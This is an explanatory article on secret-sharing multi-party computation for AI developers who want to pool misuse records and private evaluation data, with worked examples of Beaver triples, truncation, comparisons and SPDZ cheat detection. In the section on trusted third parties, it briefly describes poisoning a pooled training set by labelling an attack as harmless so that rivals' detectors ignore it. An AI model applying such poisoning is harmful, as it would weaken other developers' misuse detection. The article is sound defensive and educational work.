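# Secret-sharing multi-party computation for pooling AI developers' sensitive training and evaluation data

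## What AI developers might pool, and what secret sharing hides

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several organisations compute a result from their private data without showing those data to one another. Each participant learns only the agreed result and anything the protocol openly reveals, such as the number of records. Many MPC protocols use secret sharing, which splits each number into random-looking pieces and gives them to different computers, which then calculate on the pieces together. The textbook uses are auctions and votes. AI developers could also use MPC, because they are not allowed to show each other some of the data that would make their models safer or better tested.

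Suppose three developers each run a chatbot and keep records of attempts to misuse it, such as requests for malware, fraud scripts or dangerous biology. The records include the verdicts of the company's investigators. Each developer has trained a small model on its own records to detect harmful conversations, and each detector is weak on the kinds of abuse its developer has rarely seen. All three would get a better detector by training on the combined records, but none of them may show its records to the other two.

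Real misuse is spread across developers in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for virologists that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic also found a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of fake suitors, while another company's small model suggested replies for hired human workers and an image model made the profile pictures. OpenAI (2025) reported in October that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed was linked to an actor that OpenAI itself had disrupted the year before. OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings.

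These cases show that the evidence is spread out, but not how much a pooled detector would gain. For the dating apps, the gain might have been small, because Anthropic found that the deception was not visible within any single exchange. MPC can support either a joint training run or a joint search for matching account details, and the search would probably have helped more there.

### Why the data stay where they are

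Misuse and incident records are awkward to share for legal and commercial reasons. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value if firms fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. A firm that thinks its contribution could trigger a duty to report to a regulator will limit what it contributes. The records also concern people who may be innocent. Anthropic withheld the institutions and countries in its biology cases because it did not claim that the scientists meant harm, and identifying details could have exposed the scientists to harm.

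User conversations raise the privacy problem on a larger scale. A detector needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones, so a useful training set includes conversations from many people who did nothing wrong. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that even a developer with no commercial motive for secrecy may face legal opposition to transferring user data privately, under rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

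Hazardous-knowledge tests are sensitive because a question that checks whether a model could help someone make a weapon may itself contain information useful to that person. Bucknall and colleagues note that a leak could have national-security consequences. The Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory problems, is nonetheless open to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. Sharing a test with trusted people can work, but it gets harder as the group grows or the questions become more dangerous.

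Owners of unreleased benchmarks keep them private, even if the questions are harmless to read, because a test stops measuring general ability once its questions have entered a model's training data. An evaluator who tests a proprietary model through the developer's own interface sends the questions to the developer, who could log them. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and never on the fully held-out one.

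Other parties have rights over licensed and medical text. A publisher that licenses its archive to one developer for training has not usually agreed to let that developer share it with a rival. Developers that hold medical records have duties to patients, and the GDPR puts health data in a special category that organisations may process only under listed exceptions. Bucknall and colleagues also mention a less creditable motive for keeping training data secret, which is that secrecy makes a company harder to sue for copyright infringement.

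### What developers share today

The Forum's members do exchange a good deal. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement, after about a year in which the Forum worked with the firms' experts and lawyers to fix its scope and legal protections, as the Frontier Model Forum recounts in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning;
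- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, with details such as likely attackers and their methods;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the material, all for safety or security, including developing better systems for detecting misuse. The joint detector in the opening example would therefore serve a purpose the six firms have already accepted.

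By February 2026, the members had shared security vulnerabilities, jailbreak collections and safety protocols, and the Frontier Model Forum had used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes plans to include other frontier companies and to share tools too sensitive to publish. The Forum's accounts of the scheme do not mention pooled user conversations.

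Developers also release processed findings on their own. OpenAI publishes case studies with redacted screenshots. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is an anonymised analysis of the techniques used by 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, based on summaries of what each account did. Investigators at other companies can learn what to look for from such an analysis, but it is a poor substitute for the original conversations when training a detector.

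Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Neither could show the other its data, because the NNSA's knowledge was classified and Anthropic's user conversations were private. According to Anthropic, the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, and the NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the right labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and was right on 96.2% of prompts overall.

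Those three figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Such conversations are rare in live traffic, and the classifier raised false alarms there, for instance over discussions of news from the Middle East. Anthropic judged that the classifier still worked well, but concluded that synthetic data do not easily capture the grey areas of real conversation. This gap between synthetic and real data is the best argument for computing on the real records, if the two sides can do it without reading them.

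### One number in two pieces

Suppose a developer uses additive secret sharing to split the number 42, perhaps its count of incidents in one month, into two shares. The arithmetic uses a modulus of 1,000, so the numbers run from 0 to 999 and then start again at 0. The developer draws a random number in that range, say 917, and subtracts it from 42 to get −875, which is 125 modulo 1,000. It sends one share, 917, to computer A and the other, 125, to computer B. Adding the shares gives 1,042, which is 42 modulo 1,000.

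Computer A has learned nothing, since the developer drew 917 without regard to the secret. B's case takes one more step, because the developer did use the secret to work out 125. But for any secret *s* there is exactly one random draw, *s* − 125 modulo 1,000, that would have left B holding 125, and every draw was equally likely. So

Pr(B holds 125 | the secret is *s*) = 1/1,000 for every *s* from 0 to 999.

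The share is equally probable under every possible secret, so seeing it gives B no reason to revise its beliefs about the secret, however much computing power B has. A single share doesn't contain the secret, whereas an ordinary encrypted message does contain its text and keeps it safe only as long as nobody finds the key.

This depends on wrapping round and on using fresh randomness for each secret. If the developer had split 42 into the positive pieces 30 and 12 without wrapping round, the holder of 30 would know that the secret was at least 30. If the developer had reused 917 to hide a second secret, 50, B would have received 133 and could have seen that the two secrets differ by 8. Cutting a document in half is not secret sharing, since each holder can read its half.

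Working systems use a much larger modulus, often 2⁶⁴, and turn text into numbers before splitting it. With three computers, the data owner draws two random shares and chooses the third so that all three add up to the secret. Each share takes as much space as the secret number, so the three computers together store three times the original data. They can add secret numbers by each adding its own shares, but multiplication is harder and requires them to exchange messages.

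### Who takes part, and what each one learns

Such a computation has three roles. A data owner contributes private records, test questions or a model. A computing party holds one set of shares and runs the protocol. The recipient gets the result.

One organisation can fill more than one role. The three developers in the opening example are both data owners and recipients, and they could run the computers themselves or have outsiders do it. In a confidential evaluation, the developer would contribute its model and the evaluator its questions, and a regulator might be the only recipient of the score. It helps to consider each role separately when judging a proposal, because each gives access to different information. A computing party that is neither a data owner nor a recipient sees only random-looking numbers and whatever the protocol openly reveals. A recipient may learn a great deal from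 the result, even if it never handles a share.

Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem in evaluation, which exists when the model owner and the evaluator each require something the other wants to keep private. MPC can reduce this conflict when one side needs only a result computed from the other's data, such as a score. Secret sharing does not help if an evaluator has to read the training data directly to understand an odd result.

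### A stand-in for a trusted third party

Cryptographers define the security of MPC by comparison with an imaginary arrangement in which every data owner sends its data to a perfectly honest third party. The third party computes the agreed function, returns the result to the recipients and reveals nothing else. An MPC protocol has no such third party, and it is secure if its participants learn no more than they would in the imaginary arrangement. For the three developers, the protocol should protect their records as well as a perfectly trustworthy outside laboratory that trains the detector, hands it over and deletes the records.

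Even that laboratory would leave two problems unsolved, and the protocol does not solve them either. The first is that the output can reveal the inputs. If three developers learn that they had 60 incidents of some kind between them, the two that had 20 and 25 can combine their counts and work out that the third had 15. A trained detector contains far more information than a total, and may have memorised pieces of its training text. This does not violate the definition of security, because the developers agreed to release the result.

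The laboratory would also have to accept the data without checking them. A developer could submit careless labels, or poison the set by marking a certain kind of attack as harmless so that its rivals' detectors learn to ignore it. These problems are harder to catch with MPC, where nobody sees the records, than with ordinary sharing, where a partner can read a sample and notice that something is wrong.

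Unlike the imaginary laboratory, secret sharing is vulnerable to collusion. If computers A and B put 917 and 125 together, they recover 42 with one addition, and the developer who supplied the number may never find out. Every protocol based on secret sharing loses its secrecy if more than a set number of computing parties combine what they hold. The guarantee therefore depends partly on mathematics and partly on a judgement about the organisations that run the computers.

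### From the millionaires' problem to neural networks

Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented secret sharing in 1979. In 1982 Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could learn which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth, and in 1986 he extended the idea to any feasible computation between two parties. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave a general method for many parties in 1987. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Wigderson, and separately David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård, showed that private channels and enough honest participants make secure computation possible without unproven assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. For years the methods were too slow for practical use. The first large application came in January 2008, when Danish farmers used multi-party computation for an auction of sugar-beet contracts.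 Payman Mohassel and Yupeng Zhang brought the approach to neural networks in 2017 with SecureML. In their system, data owners split their records between two servers that they trust not to collude, and the servers train the model on the shares.

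## Calculating on shares: addition, multiplication and comparison

SecureML's two servers hold only random-looking numbers, but they have to do the same arithmetic as an ordinary training program, nearly all of which is addition, multiplication and comparison. Adding shares takes almost no work. Multiplying them requires a short exchange of messages and some random numbers prepared beforehand, and comparing them requires much more of both.

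### Addition, and multiplication by a public number

Suppose two computing parties, A and B, use the modulus of 1,000 from the earlier example. One data owner shares the number 7 by giving 612 to A and 395 to B, which add up to 1,007, or 7 modulo 1,000. Another shares 5 by giving 841 to A and 164 to B, which add up to 1,005. To add the two secrets, each party adds the shares it holds. A gets 612 + 841 = 1,453, which is 453 modulo 1,000, and B gets 395 + 164 = 559. These are shares of the answer, since 453 + 559 = 1,012, which is 12 modulo 1,000. The parties have sent each other nothing, and neither has learned 7, 5 or 12.

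Multiplying a secret by a public number works the same way. To triple the 7, A computes 3 × 612, which is 836 modulo 1,000, and B computes 3 × 395, which is 185. These shares add up to 1,021, which is 21 modulo 1,000. To add a public number to a secret, only one party adds it to its share, or it would count twice. The parties can therefore compute any weighted sum of secrets without exchanging messages, provided the weights are public. A layer of a neural network is mostly a large set of weighted sums, so running an openly published model on secret data takes much less communication than running a secret one.

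### Multiplying two secrets

Multiplying 7 by 5 is harder. In shares, the product is (612 + 395) × (841 + 164). Two of its four terms, 612 × 164 and 395 × 841, multiply a number held by A by one held by B, and neither party may give its share to the other.

Donald Beaver's solution, from 1991, is to prepare a random multiplication in advance and use it to disguise the real one. A Beaver triple consists of shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c = ab. Neither party knows a, b or c. With x for the 7 and y for the 5, the whole calculation looks like this:

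| Number | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 612 | 395 |
| y | 5 | 841 | 164 |
| a | 3 | 500 | 503 |
| b | 9 | 250 | 759 |
| c = ab | 27 | 900 | 127 |
| e = x − a | 4 | 112 | 892 |
| d = y − b | −4 | 591 | 405 |
| xy | 35 | 884 | 151 |

Each party first subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The parties then open e and d, meaning that they exchange those shares and add them up. They find e = 4 and d = 996, which stands for −4, because numbers in the upper half of the range represent negatives. Since x = a + e and y = b + d,

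xy = (a + e)(b + d) = c + eb + da + ed.

Both parties now know e and d, so every term on the right is either a secret times a public number or entirely public. A includes the public term ed and gets 900 + 4 × 250 − 4 × 500 − 16 = −116, which is 884 modulo 1,000. B leaves that term out and gets 127 + 4 × 759 − 4 × 503 = 1,151, which reduces to 151. The two shares add up to 1,035, which reduces to 35.

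Opening e reveals nothing about x, for the same reason that a single share doesn't. Whoever made the triple chose a uniformly at random from the whole range, so every x is equally consistent with e = 4. (The example uses a small a and b only to keep the sums short.) This secrecy fails if either party knows a, because that party can compute x as e + a.

It also fails if the parties use a triple twice, just as reusing 917 for a second secret revealed the difference between the two secrets. If they later multiply a secret 11 with the same a, they open 11 − 3 = 8. This is 4 more than the earlier e, so they learn that the new secret is 4 more than x. Every multiplication therefore needs a fresh triple, and training even a modest model requires a great many.

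The parties can reduce this communication by treating x, y, a, b and c as whole matrices and opening X − A and Y − B once. For an n × m matrix times an m × p matrix, they open nm + mp numbers instead of the 2nmp that separate multiplications would require. They can also run any number of independent products in the same round of messages. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeilTune*, a system for training adapters on shares, that the number of rounds depends on how many steps must follow one another, not on how many values each step handles.

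### Where the triples come from

The parties can prepare triples before any data arrive, because triples do not depend on the data. This preparation is called the offline phase, and the computation on the real inputs is called the online phase. There are three common ways to prepare triples.

The simplest source of triples is a dealer, an outside party that draws a and b, multiplies them and sends out shares of all three numbers. It never sees the data or the opened values. It also has little to send, because it can agree a short random seed with each party, from which the party generates most of its shares, leaving only one correcting number per triple to send. But if the dealer passes a to one of the computing parties, that party can work out x, so privacy depends on the two not colluding. *Curl*, by Santos, Mouris and colleagues, presents a framework for running language models on shares.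 It describes the trusted dealer as the more common choice and uses one.

Without a dealer, each party draws its own shares of a and b, and the hard part is sharing the product. In the example, ab is the sum of four terms. A can compute 500 × 250 alone, and B can compute 503 × 759. Neither can compute the cross terms, 500 × 759 and 503 × 250, alone, because each combines one of A's numbers with one of B's. Modulo 1,000, the four terms are 0, 777, 500 and 750. They add up to 2,027, which reduces to 27, the correct value of ab.

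Oblivious transfer handles the cross terms. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes it as a protocol in which a sender offers several messages and a receiver collects one, without the sender learning which or the receiver learning the others. To share 500 × 759, B writes 759 in binary. For each binary digit, A offers two messages: a random number, and the same random number plus 500 times that digit's place value. B collects the first if the digit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The sum of what B collects, minus the sum of A's random numbers, is 500 × 759, so the two sides hold shares of it. With 64-bit numbers, a triple takes 128 such transfers. In this plain form they carry about 2 kilobytes, compared with 8 bytes for the dealer's correcting number. Later versions send less data, but oblivious transfer still puts a heavy load on the network.

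Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, needs less traffic but more computing. A encrypts its 500 under its own key and sends it to B. B multiplies the encrypted number by 759, subtracts a random number and sends the result back. A decrypts it to get one share of the cross term, and B keeps the random number as the other. One encrypted message can hold thousands of numbers, which reduces the traffic and computing needed for each. The encryption has to support only one multiplication, so this takes far less computing than running a whole neural network under encryption.

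Developers therefore choose between trusting one more organisation, sending more data and buying more computing time. Two developers with a fast private link might prefer oblivious transfer, but on an ordinary connection they would probably do better with encryption. Both methods depend on mathematical problems being hard to solve, whereas a dealer's triples can be perfectly random.

A third computing party can make triples unnecessary. In *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split each secret into three shares and give each party two of them, so that for every cross term, some party already holds both shares. To multiply two lists of numbers and add up the products, each party sends a single number, however long the lists are. However, any two of the three parties can together reconstruct everything.

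### Fractions, and what happens to the extra digits

Shares are whole numbers, but model weights and activations are fractions, so almost all systems use fixed-point encoding, which multiplies each fraction by a power of two and rounds it. With 16 fractional bits, the parties store 1.5 as 1.5 × 2¹⁶ = 98,304. They work modulo 2⁶⁴, in what cryptographers call a 64-bit ring. Floating-point numbers, which ordinary training uses, are much slower to compute with on shares. *SoK* (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, 2025), a survey of this problem, reports that adding two of them takes 49 rounds of communication in the best published protocol.

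Multiplication doubles the number of fractional digits. In the small decimal example, which keeps one digit after the point, 1.5 is stored as 15 and 2.5 as 25. Their product is 375, which has two digits after the point and means 3.75. The parties must drop the last digit, a step called truncation, to get 37, which means 3.7. Otherwise the numbers would outgrow the modulus after a few multiplications.

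In SecureML's method, each party truncates its own share without sending anything. Suppose A holds 917 and B holds 458, which add up to 1,375, or 375 modulo 1,000. A drops the last digit and keeps 91. B subtracts its share from 1,000 to get 542, drops the last digit to get 54, and subtracts that from 1,000 to get 946. The new shares add up to 1,037, or 37 modulo 1,000, which is 375 without its last digit.

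Now suppose the random draw had given A 200 and B 175. A keeps 20 and B ends up with 918. These add up to 938, which stands for −62, so the parties have turned 3.75 into −6.2. B's recipe works only if the two original shares add up to more than 1,000 and wrap round, and 200 + 175 doesn't. For a secret of 375, the recipe fails whenever A's share is 375 or less, which is more than a third of the time.

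A 64-bit ring makes the failure rare but the resulting error larger. With 16 fractional bits, a product whose true value is x is represented by an integer of magnitude about |x| × 2³² in a ring of 2⁶⁴ values, so the chance of failure is about |x| × 2⁻³². This agrees with the formula in *CrypTen* (2021), a widely used framework. Xie and colleagues use |x| × 2⁻³¹, twice as much, which matches the upper bound that *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) takes from SecureML. When the failure occurs, the result is off by about 2³², or more than four billion.

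For a product near 1, even the higher estimate is one failure in two billion. Failures become a problem with large products and with large numbers of products. Xie and colleagues found values of about 1,500 in the upper layers of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, that the model has to square. By their formula, each of these squares has about a one in a thousand chance of failing. They divide the values by 4 before squaring, which makes failures 16 times rarer.

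Santos and colleagues estimated the effect on GPT-2, an early language model, which needs at least 2²⁰ (about a million) truncations to process 64 tokens, the word fragments a model reads. If every product were as large as their encoding allows, about 16 truncations would go wrong. They ran a million truncations 30 times in CrypTen and counted an average of 15.83 errors per run. Real activations are mostly smaller, so this is a pessimistic case, but a single error of four billion can be enough to spoil a prediction.

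The simplest protection is to leave more spare bits in the ring. Under Lu and colleagues' rule of thumb, the product of two 16-bit inputs needs 32 bits and a failure rate of 2⁻³² needs another 32, which fills a 64-bit ring. Piranha, a framework for running such protocols on graphics processors, recommended 26 fractional bits. That leaves too few spare bits, and a product of 1 fails about once in 4,096 times. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues recount that later researchers found Piranha's experiments had not drawn their random values properly, which hid the failures, and suggested 15 bits instead.

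Exact truncation avoids the large error by computing in secret whether the shares wrapped round and correcting for it. Under the formula in *Efficient and High-Accuracy Secure Two-Party Protocols for a Class of Functions* (2025), dropping 16 bits from a 64-bit number at the usual 128-bit security level takes about 2,450 bits of communication, plus the communication needed to detect the wrap. Local truncation takes none. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) uses a helper to reduce the communication for preparing each truncation's randomness to a single number.

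Lu and colleagues shrink the modulus along with the number. In the failed example above, the parties got 938 instead of 37. The error is 901, which is one more than a multiple of 100, so if the parties switch to working modulo 100 after dropping the digit, 938 becomes 38, which is correct up to rounding. The parties then need a small lookup table, prepared in advance, to return to the larger modulus.

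Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues mix truncation methods, choosing one for each layer of the network. With three parties and shares of only 32 bits, they ran an already trained image classifier, VGG-16, at its ordinary accuracy, with no extra messages for truncation in the online phase. In training, a truncation failure can persist in later updates, so Xie and colleagues keep efficient truncation but discard the damaged steps.

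### Whether cheap truncation weakens the proof

Cryptographers have also disputed whether the more efficient methods are strictly secure, meaning that they reveal no more than an honest third party would. Many of these methods round at random. If asked to drop the last digit of 375, the imaginary third party would return 37 or 38 with equal probability and tell nobody which way it had rounded or why. According to Santos and colleagues, Li and colleagues noticed that in several popular protocols the rounding is instead determined by the dropped digits and numbers that the parties have already seen, so it carries some information about those digits.

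The objection led some designers to switch to exact truncation. Santos and colleagues instead changed the definition. In their version, an imaginary third party picks a random cutoff, announces it, and rounds up if the dropped digits exceed it. They prove that a protocol by Daniel Escudero and colleagues meets this definition when the parties are semi-honest, meaning they follow the rules but try to learn what they can. They also argue that announcing the cutoff makes no real difference, because anyone who saw many random roundings of one secret could estimate the dropped digits just as well without it.

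This theorem covers one protocol, and Santos and colleagues say that others qualify after adjustments for their large errors. The result is therefore narrower than Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues suggest when they describe it as showing that all the earlier schemes can be proved secure. SecureML's local method is one of those with large errors. *VeilTune*'s proof does not settle whether this local method is secure, because Xie and colleagues assume an ideal multiplication that returns fresh random shares of the truncated product, whereas local truncation calculates each new share from the old one.

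The practical risk looks small. Local truncation involves no messages, so neither party sees anything new during this step, and any leak must come through rounding and errors in the result they finally open. Developers who want a proof without this gap can use exact truncation, which is slower.

A protocol that tolerates small errors may let a malicious party, which may break the rules, choose those errors. An analysis announced by the IACR, the cryptologists' professional association, tested this risk in MaSTer, a truncation protocol designed to resist malicious parties. It used three attacks to try to make an image classifier give wrong answers. The effect was negligible under realistic constraints, although some networks and settings were more vulnerable.

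### Comparing numbers nobody can see

Neural networks constantly compare numbers. The common activation function ReLU, for instance, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. To compare x with y, the parties subtract y from x and check whether the difference is negative.

A single share does not reveal the secret's sign. If A holds 612, the secret could be 7, with B holding 395, or −7, with B holding 381. In binary, the sign is the top digit of the sum of the shares, which depends on the carries from all the digits below. Addition and multiplication modulo 2⁶⁴ cannot directly extract a single digit.

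The parties therefore convert to shares of bits. Each writes its share in binary and splits every bit into two random bits that add up to it modulo 2, so a 1 becomes either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. They then add the two binary numbers as an electronic circuit would. Adding bits modulo 2 requires no communication, but working out a carry requires multiplying bits, which they do using Beaver triples made of single bits. Passing the carry along 64 places one at a time would take far too many rounds, so the circuit combines neighbouring places in pairs, then fours, then eights, and finishes in six levels. The parties then hold shares of the top bit, which they convert back into shares modulo 2⁶⁴. To finish a ReLU, they multiply the original number by one minus that bit.

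In *VeilTune*, each party sends 432 bytes for a full comparison and 16 bytes for a multiplication, which consist of one 8-byte share of e and one of d. A comparison therefore requires each party to send about 27 times as much data. It also takes several rounds, while a multiplication takes one.

When the parties know that a number is small, they can compare fewer digits. In the decimal example, they can keep only the last two digits of each share. The shares of 7 become 12 and 95, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. The shares of −7 become 12 and 81, which add up to 93, the two-digit form of −7. Xie and colleagues do the same in binary, which reduces the number of bytes needed to 192 with 32 bits and 88 with 16. They also drop low-order digits where a slightly wrong comparison does no harm, such as when finding a maximum, since either of two nearly equal numbers gives almost the same result.

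### Moving the work offline

The parties can avoid the circuit by using a lookup table. Suppose the secret x is a digit from 0 to 9 and the parties want shares of f(x) for some function f. A dealer picks a random digit r, say 6, and makes a list of ten numbers, all zero except for a 1 at position 6. It gives the parties shares of r and of every entry. If x is 8, the parties open x − r modulo 10, which is 2 and reveals nothing about x because r is random. Each party then rotates its list of shares by two places, which moves the hidden 1 to position 8. It multiplies its shares of the entries by the public values f(0) to f(9) and adds up the results. Every entry except the one at position 8 is zero, so the parties now hold shares of f(8) after a single opening, however complicated f is.

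However, the list needs one entry for every possible input, and a 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible values. Santos and colleagues shorten the list by replacing groups of neighbouring entries with their average, which works for smooth functions such as logarithms because neighbouring entries are very similar. For logarithms and reciprocals, their method needed up to 19 times fewer rounds and less communication than CrypTen.

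Function secret sharing shrinks the list instead. The dealer gives each party a short key, which the party uses to calculate its share of the function's value at the masked input. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) describes this as splitting a function into two function shares whose outputs add up to the right answer. A comparison then needs very little communication in the online phase, which helps most when the computing parties are in different cities and each round of messages adds a delay.

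In function secret sharing, the parties can use each key only once, so a dealer must generate keys in bulk and deliver them before the computation starts. Huang and colleagues found that generating and distributing these keys, which run to several gigabytes, accounted for most of the method's overhead. They also criticise earlier papers for reporting only the online phase, as though the keys were already in place. Function secret sharing is practical mainly between two parties, but three developers could still use it by sending their shares to two computing parties.

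### Why the small functions cost the most

In ordinary computing, matrix products take up most of the time in a language model, and the functions between them are an afterthought. On shares it is the other way round. When Xie and colleagues measured a training step built from standard components, matrix products accounted for only 9% of the communication. The pretrained weights were public, so most products needed no messages. Nearly all the rest went on three functions:

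- **GELU**, a smooth relative of ReLU, has no exact formula in additions and multiplications. Xie and colleagues use a polynomial of degree 7 for inputs between −4 and 4 and treat the function as ReLU elsewhere, which takes two comparisons for every value and a chain of multiplications.
- **Softmax** turns scores into proportions that add up to 1. The parties find the largest score in a knockout tournament of comparisons, approximate an exponential for every score with a polynomial and seven successive squarings, and divide by the total.
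- **Layer normalisation** rescales a list of values by its spread, which requires one over a square root. The parties compare the spread with 41 powers of two to find its rough size, then improve a first guess in two steps.

A much simpler model shows the same pattern. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* counts the operations in a small network that predicts how strongly a drug binds to a protein. One prediction takes about 2.58 million multiplications and additions, all of them local, and only 12,624 comparisons. The comparisons cause 36 of the 37 rounds, and the last round delivers the answer. Finding the largest of 76 values in each of 48 lists takes 21 of those rounds, because the values are compared in a tournament with seven stages of three rounds each.

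Keeping the weights secret increases the communication needed for matrix products, but they often still need less than the activation functions. In one feed-forward layer of RoBERTa-large with 128 tokens, for example, the inputs form a 128 × 1,024 matrix and the weights a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix. With a matrix triple, each party opens about 4.3 million numbers, or 35 megabytes. The layer produces 524,288 values, and each goes through GELU, which takes two comparisons. At 192 bytes per comparison, these come to about 200 megabytes, not counting the multiplications for the polynomial.

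## Choosing the computing parties and what they are trusted not to do

The traffic figures for RoBERTa assume two computing parties that follow the rules and never combine their shares. Developers can rely less on the parties' honesty if they add parties or checks, but either makes the computation slower and increases traffic. They have to decide how many organisations will compute, which ones, and how many of them could be dishonest without exposing the data.

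### How many parties, and how many may collude

A corrupt party is one that an attacker controls or that secretly cooperates with others to learn the data. According to *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), corrupt parties learn nothing if their number is below the threshold that each scheme sets, but they can learn everything if it is above that threshold.

Two parties with additive shares can tolerate one corrupt party, but if either loses its share, the other is left with a meaningless random number.

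The three-party scheme of Lu and colleagues, which gives each party two of three pieces, is an example of replicated secret sharing. To tolerate *t* corrupt parties out of *n*, the data owner makes one piece for every group of *t* parties and gives it to every party outside that group, so each group lacks one piece. Each secret number needs ten pieces when there are five parties and two may be corrupt, and 352,716 when there are 21 parties and ten may be corrupt.

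Shamir's scheme avoids this growth, because each party holds one number however many parties there are. To share 42 among three parties, the data owner picks a random slope, say 310, and takes points on the line 42 + 310*x*. Party 1 gets 352, party 2 gets 662 and party 3 gets 972. The arithmetic is modulo 997, a prime number, because recovering a secret can require division, which does not always work modulo 1,000. Any two parties can recover the secret, which is the line's value at *x* = 0. Parties 1 and 2, for instance, compute 2 × 352 − 662 = 42. A single point reveals nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is exactly one line through that point. To tolerate *t* corrupt parties, the data owner uses a curve of degree *t*, which takes *t* + 1 points to determine.

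This scheme needs an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the parties are corrupt, because of how it handles multiplication. If each party multiplies its point on one line by its point on another, the products lie on a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, multiplying two curves of degree *t* gives a curve of degree 2*t*, so the parties need 2*t* + 1 points. They then use shared random numbers to reduce the degree to *t*, since it would otherwise double with every multiplication.

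Zhou (2026), in *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training over Z2k via RMFE-Based Packing*, uses Shamir sharing to train small image classifiers with three or more parties. Processors are fastest at arithmetic modulo a power of two, but the divisions that Shamir sharing requires can fail there. Zhou avoids this problem by computing on short lists of such numbers, each of which can hold up to three secrets. With three parties, training a small network to recognise handwritten digits took 47 minutes, against 45 minutes for ABY3, a protocol built for exactly three. Training time grew almost in proportion to the number of parties from 3 to 21. However, Zhou ran all the parties on one server with simulated network limits and assumed that they were semi-honest, so 21 real organisations would probably need longer.

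Protocols in the SPDZ family, which began in 2012, use additive shares among any number of parties and tolerate the corruption of all but one.

| Scheme | Corrupt parties tolerated | If one party drops out | How cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, two parties | 1 of 2 | The run stops and the data owners must submit again | Fixed at two parties |
| Replicated, three parties | 1 of 3 | The other two hold every piece and can restart | Exponentially with the number of parties |
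| Shamir, *n* parties | Fewer than half | The others can recover the data, but need 2*t* + 1 parties to go on multiplying | Roughly in proportion to *n* |
| SPDZ family, *n* parties | All but one | The run stops and the data owners must submit again | Preparation grows roughly with the number of pairs of parties |

The SPDZ family has a major advantage for developers who run the computers themselves, even though it looks fragile in the table. If three developers use replicated sharing, two of them working together can rebuild the third's records. With SPDZ, rebuilding a developer's records requires the share on that developer's own machine, so the developer does not have to trust either rival to keep its data secret.

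### Parties that break the rules

Protocols designed for semi-honest parties, which follow the rules, can leak data to malicious ones, as well as give wrong answers.

Suppose two parties may release an incident count only if it is at least 10. The protocol multiplies the count by a secret flag, which is 1 if the count is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. If the count is 7, the result should be 0. To multiply with a Beaver triple, the parties open e, which is the flag minus a random number. If party B adds 1 to its share of e, the protocol computes (0 + 1) × 7. B waits for A's share of the result, combines it with its own to get 7, and then sends A a false share that makes A see 0.

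SPDZ prevents this with authentication tags. The parties hold shares of a key that none of them knows. For each secret number, they also hold shares of a tag, which is the number multiplied by the key. If the secret number is 42 and the key is 300, the tag is 636 modulo 997.

| Number | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 42 | 917 | 122 |
| Key | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Tag | 636 | 400 | 236 |

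When the parties open the secret, B sends 132 instead of 122, so both see 52. Each party then multiplies the opened number by its share of the key and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. A gets 400 − 52 × 100, which is 185 modulo 997, and B gets 236 − 52 × 200, which is 803. With the correct number, these results would add up to 0, but they add up to 988, so A knows something is wrong. To hide its lie, B would have to correct its result by 10 times the key, and it has one chance in 997 of guessing the right correction. Real systems use far larger numbers. The parties must also commit to their results before revealing them, because otherwise B could wait for A's 185 and answer with 812.

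The parties can add tags and multiply them by public numbers just as they do with shares, so they can keep the tags up to date without sending messages. They can also check thousands of opened numbers at once by testing a random combination of them. Some moduli make cheating easier. For example, modulo 1,000, a cheat who adds 500 only has to guess whether the key is odd or even. SPDZ2k, the version for arithmetic modulo a power of two, adds extra digits to prevent this.

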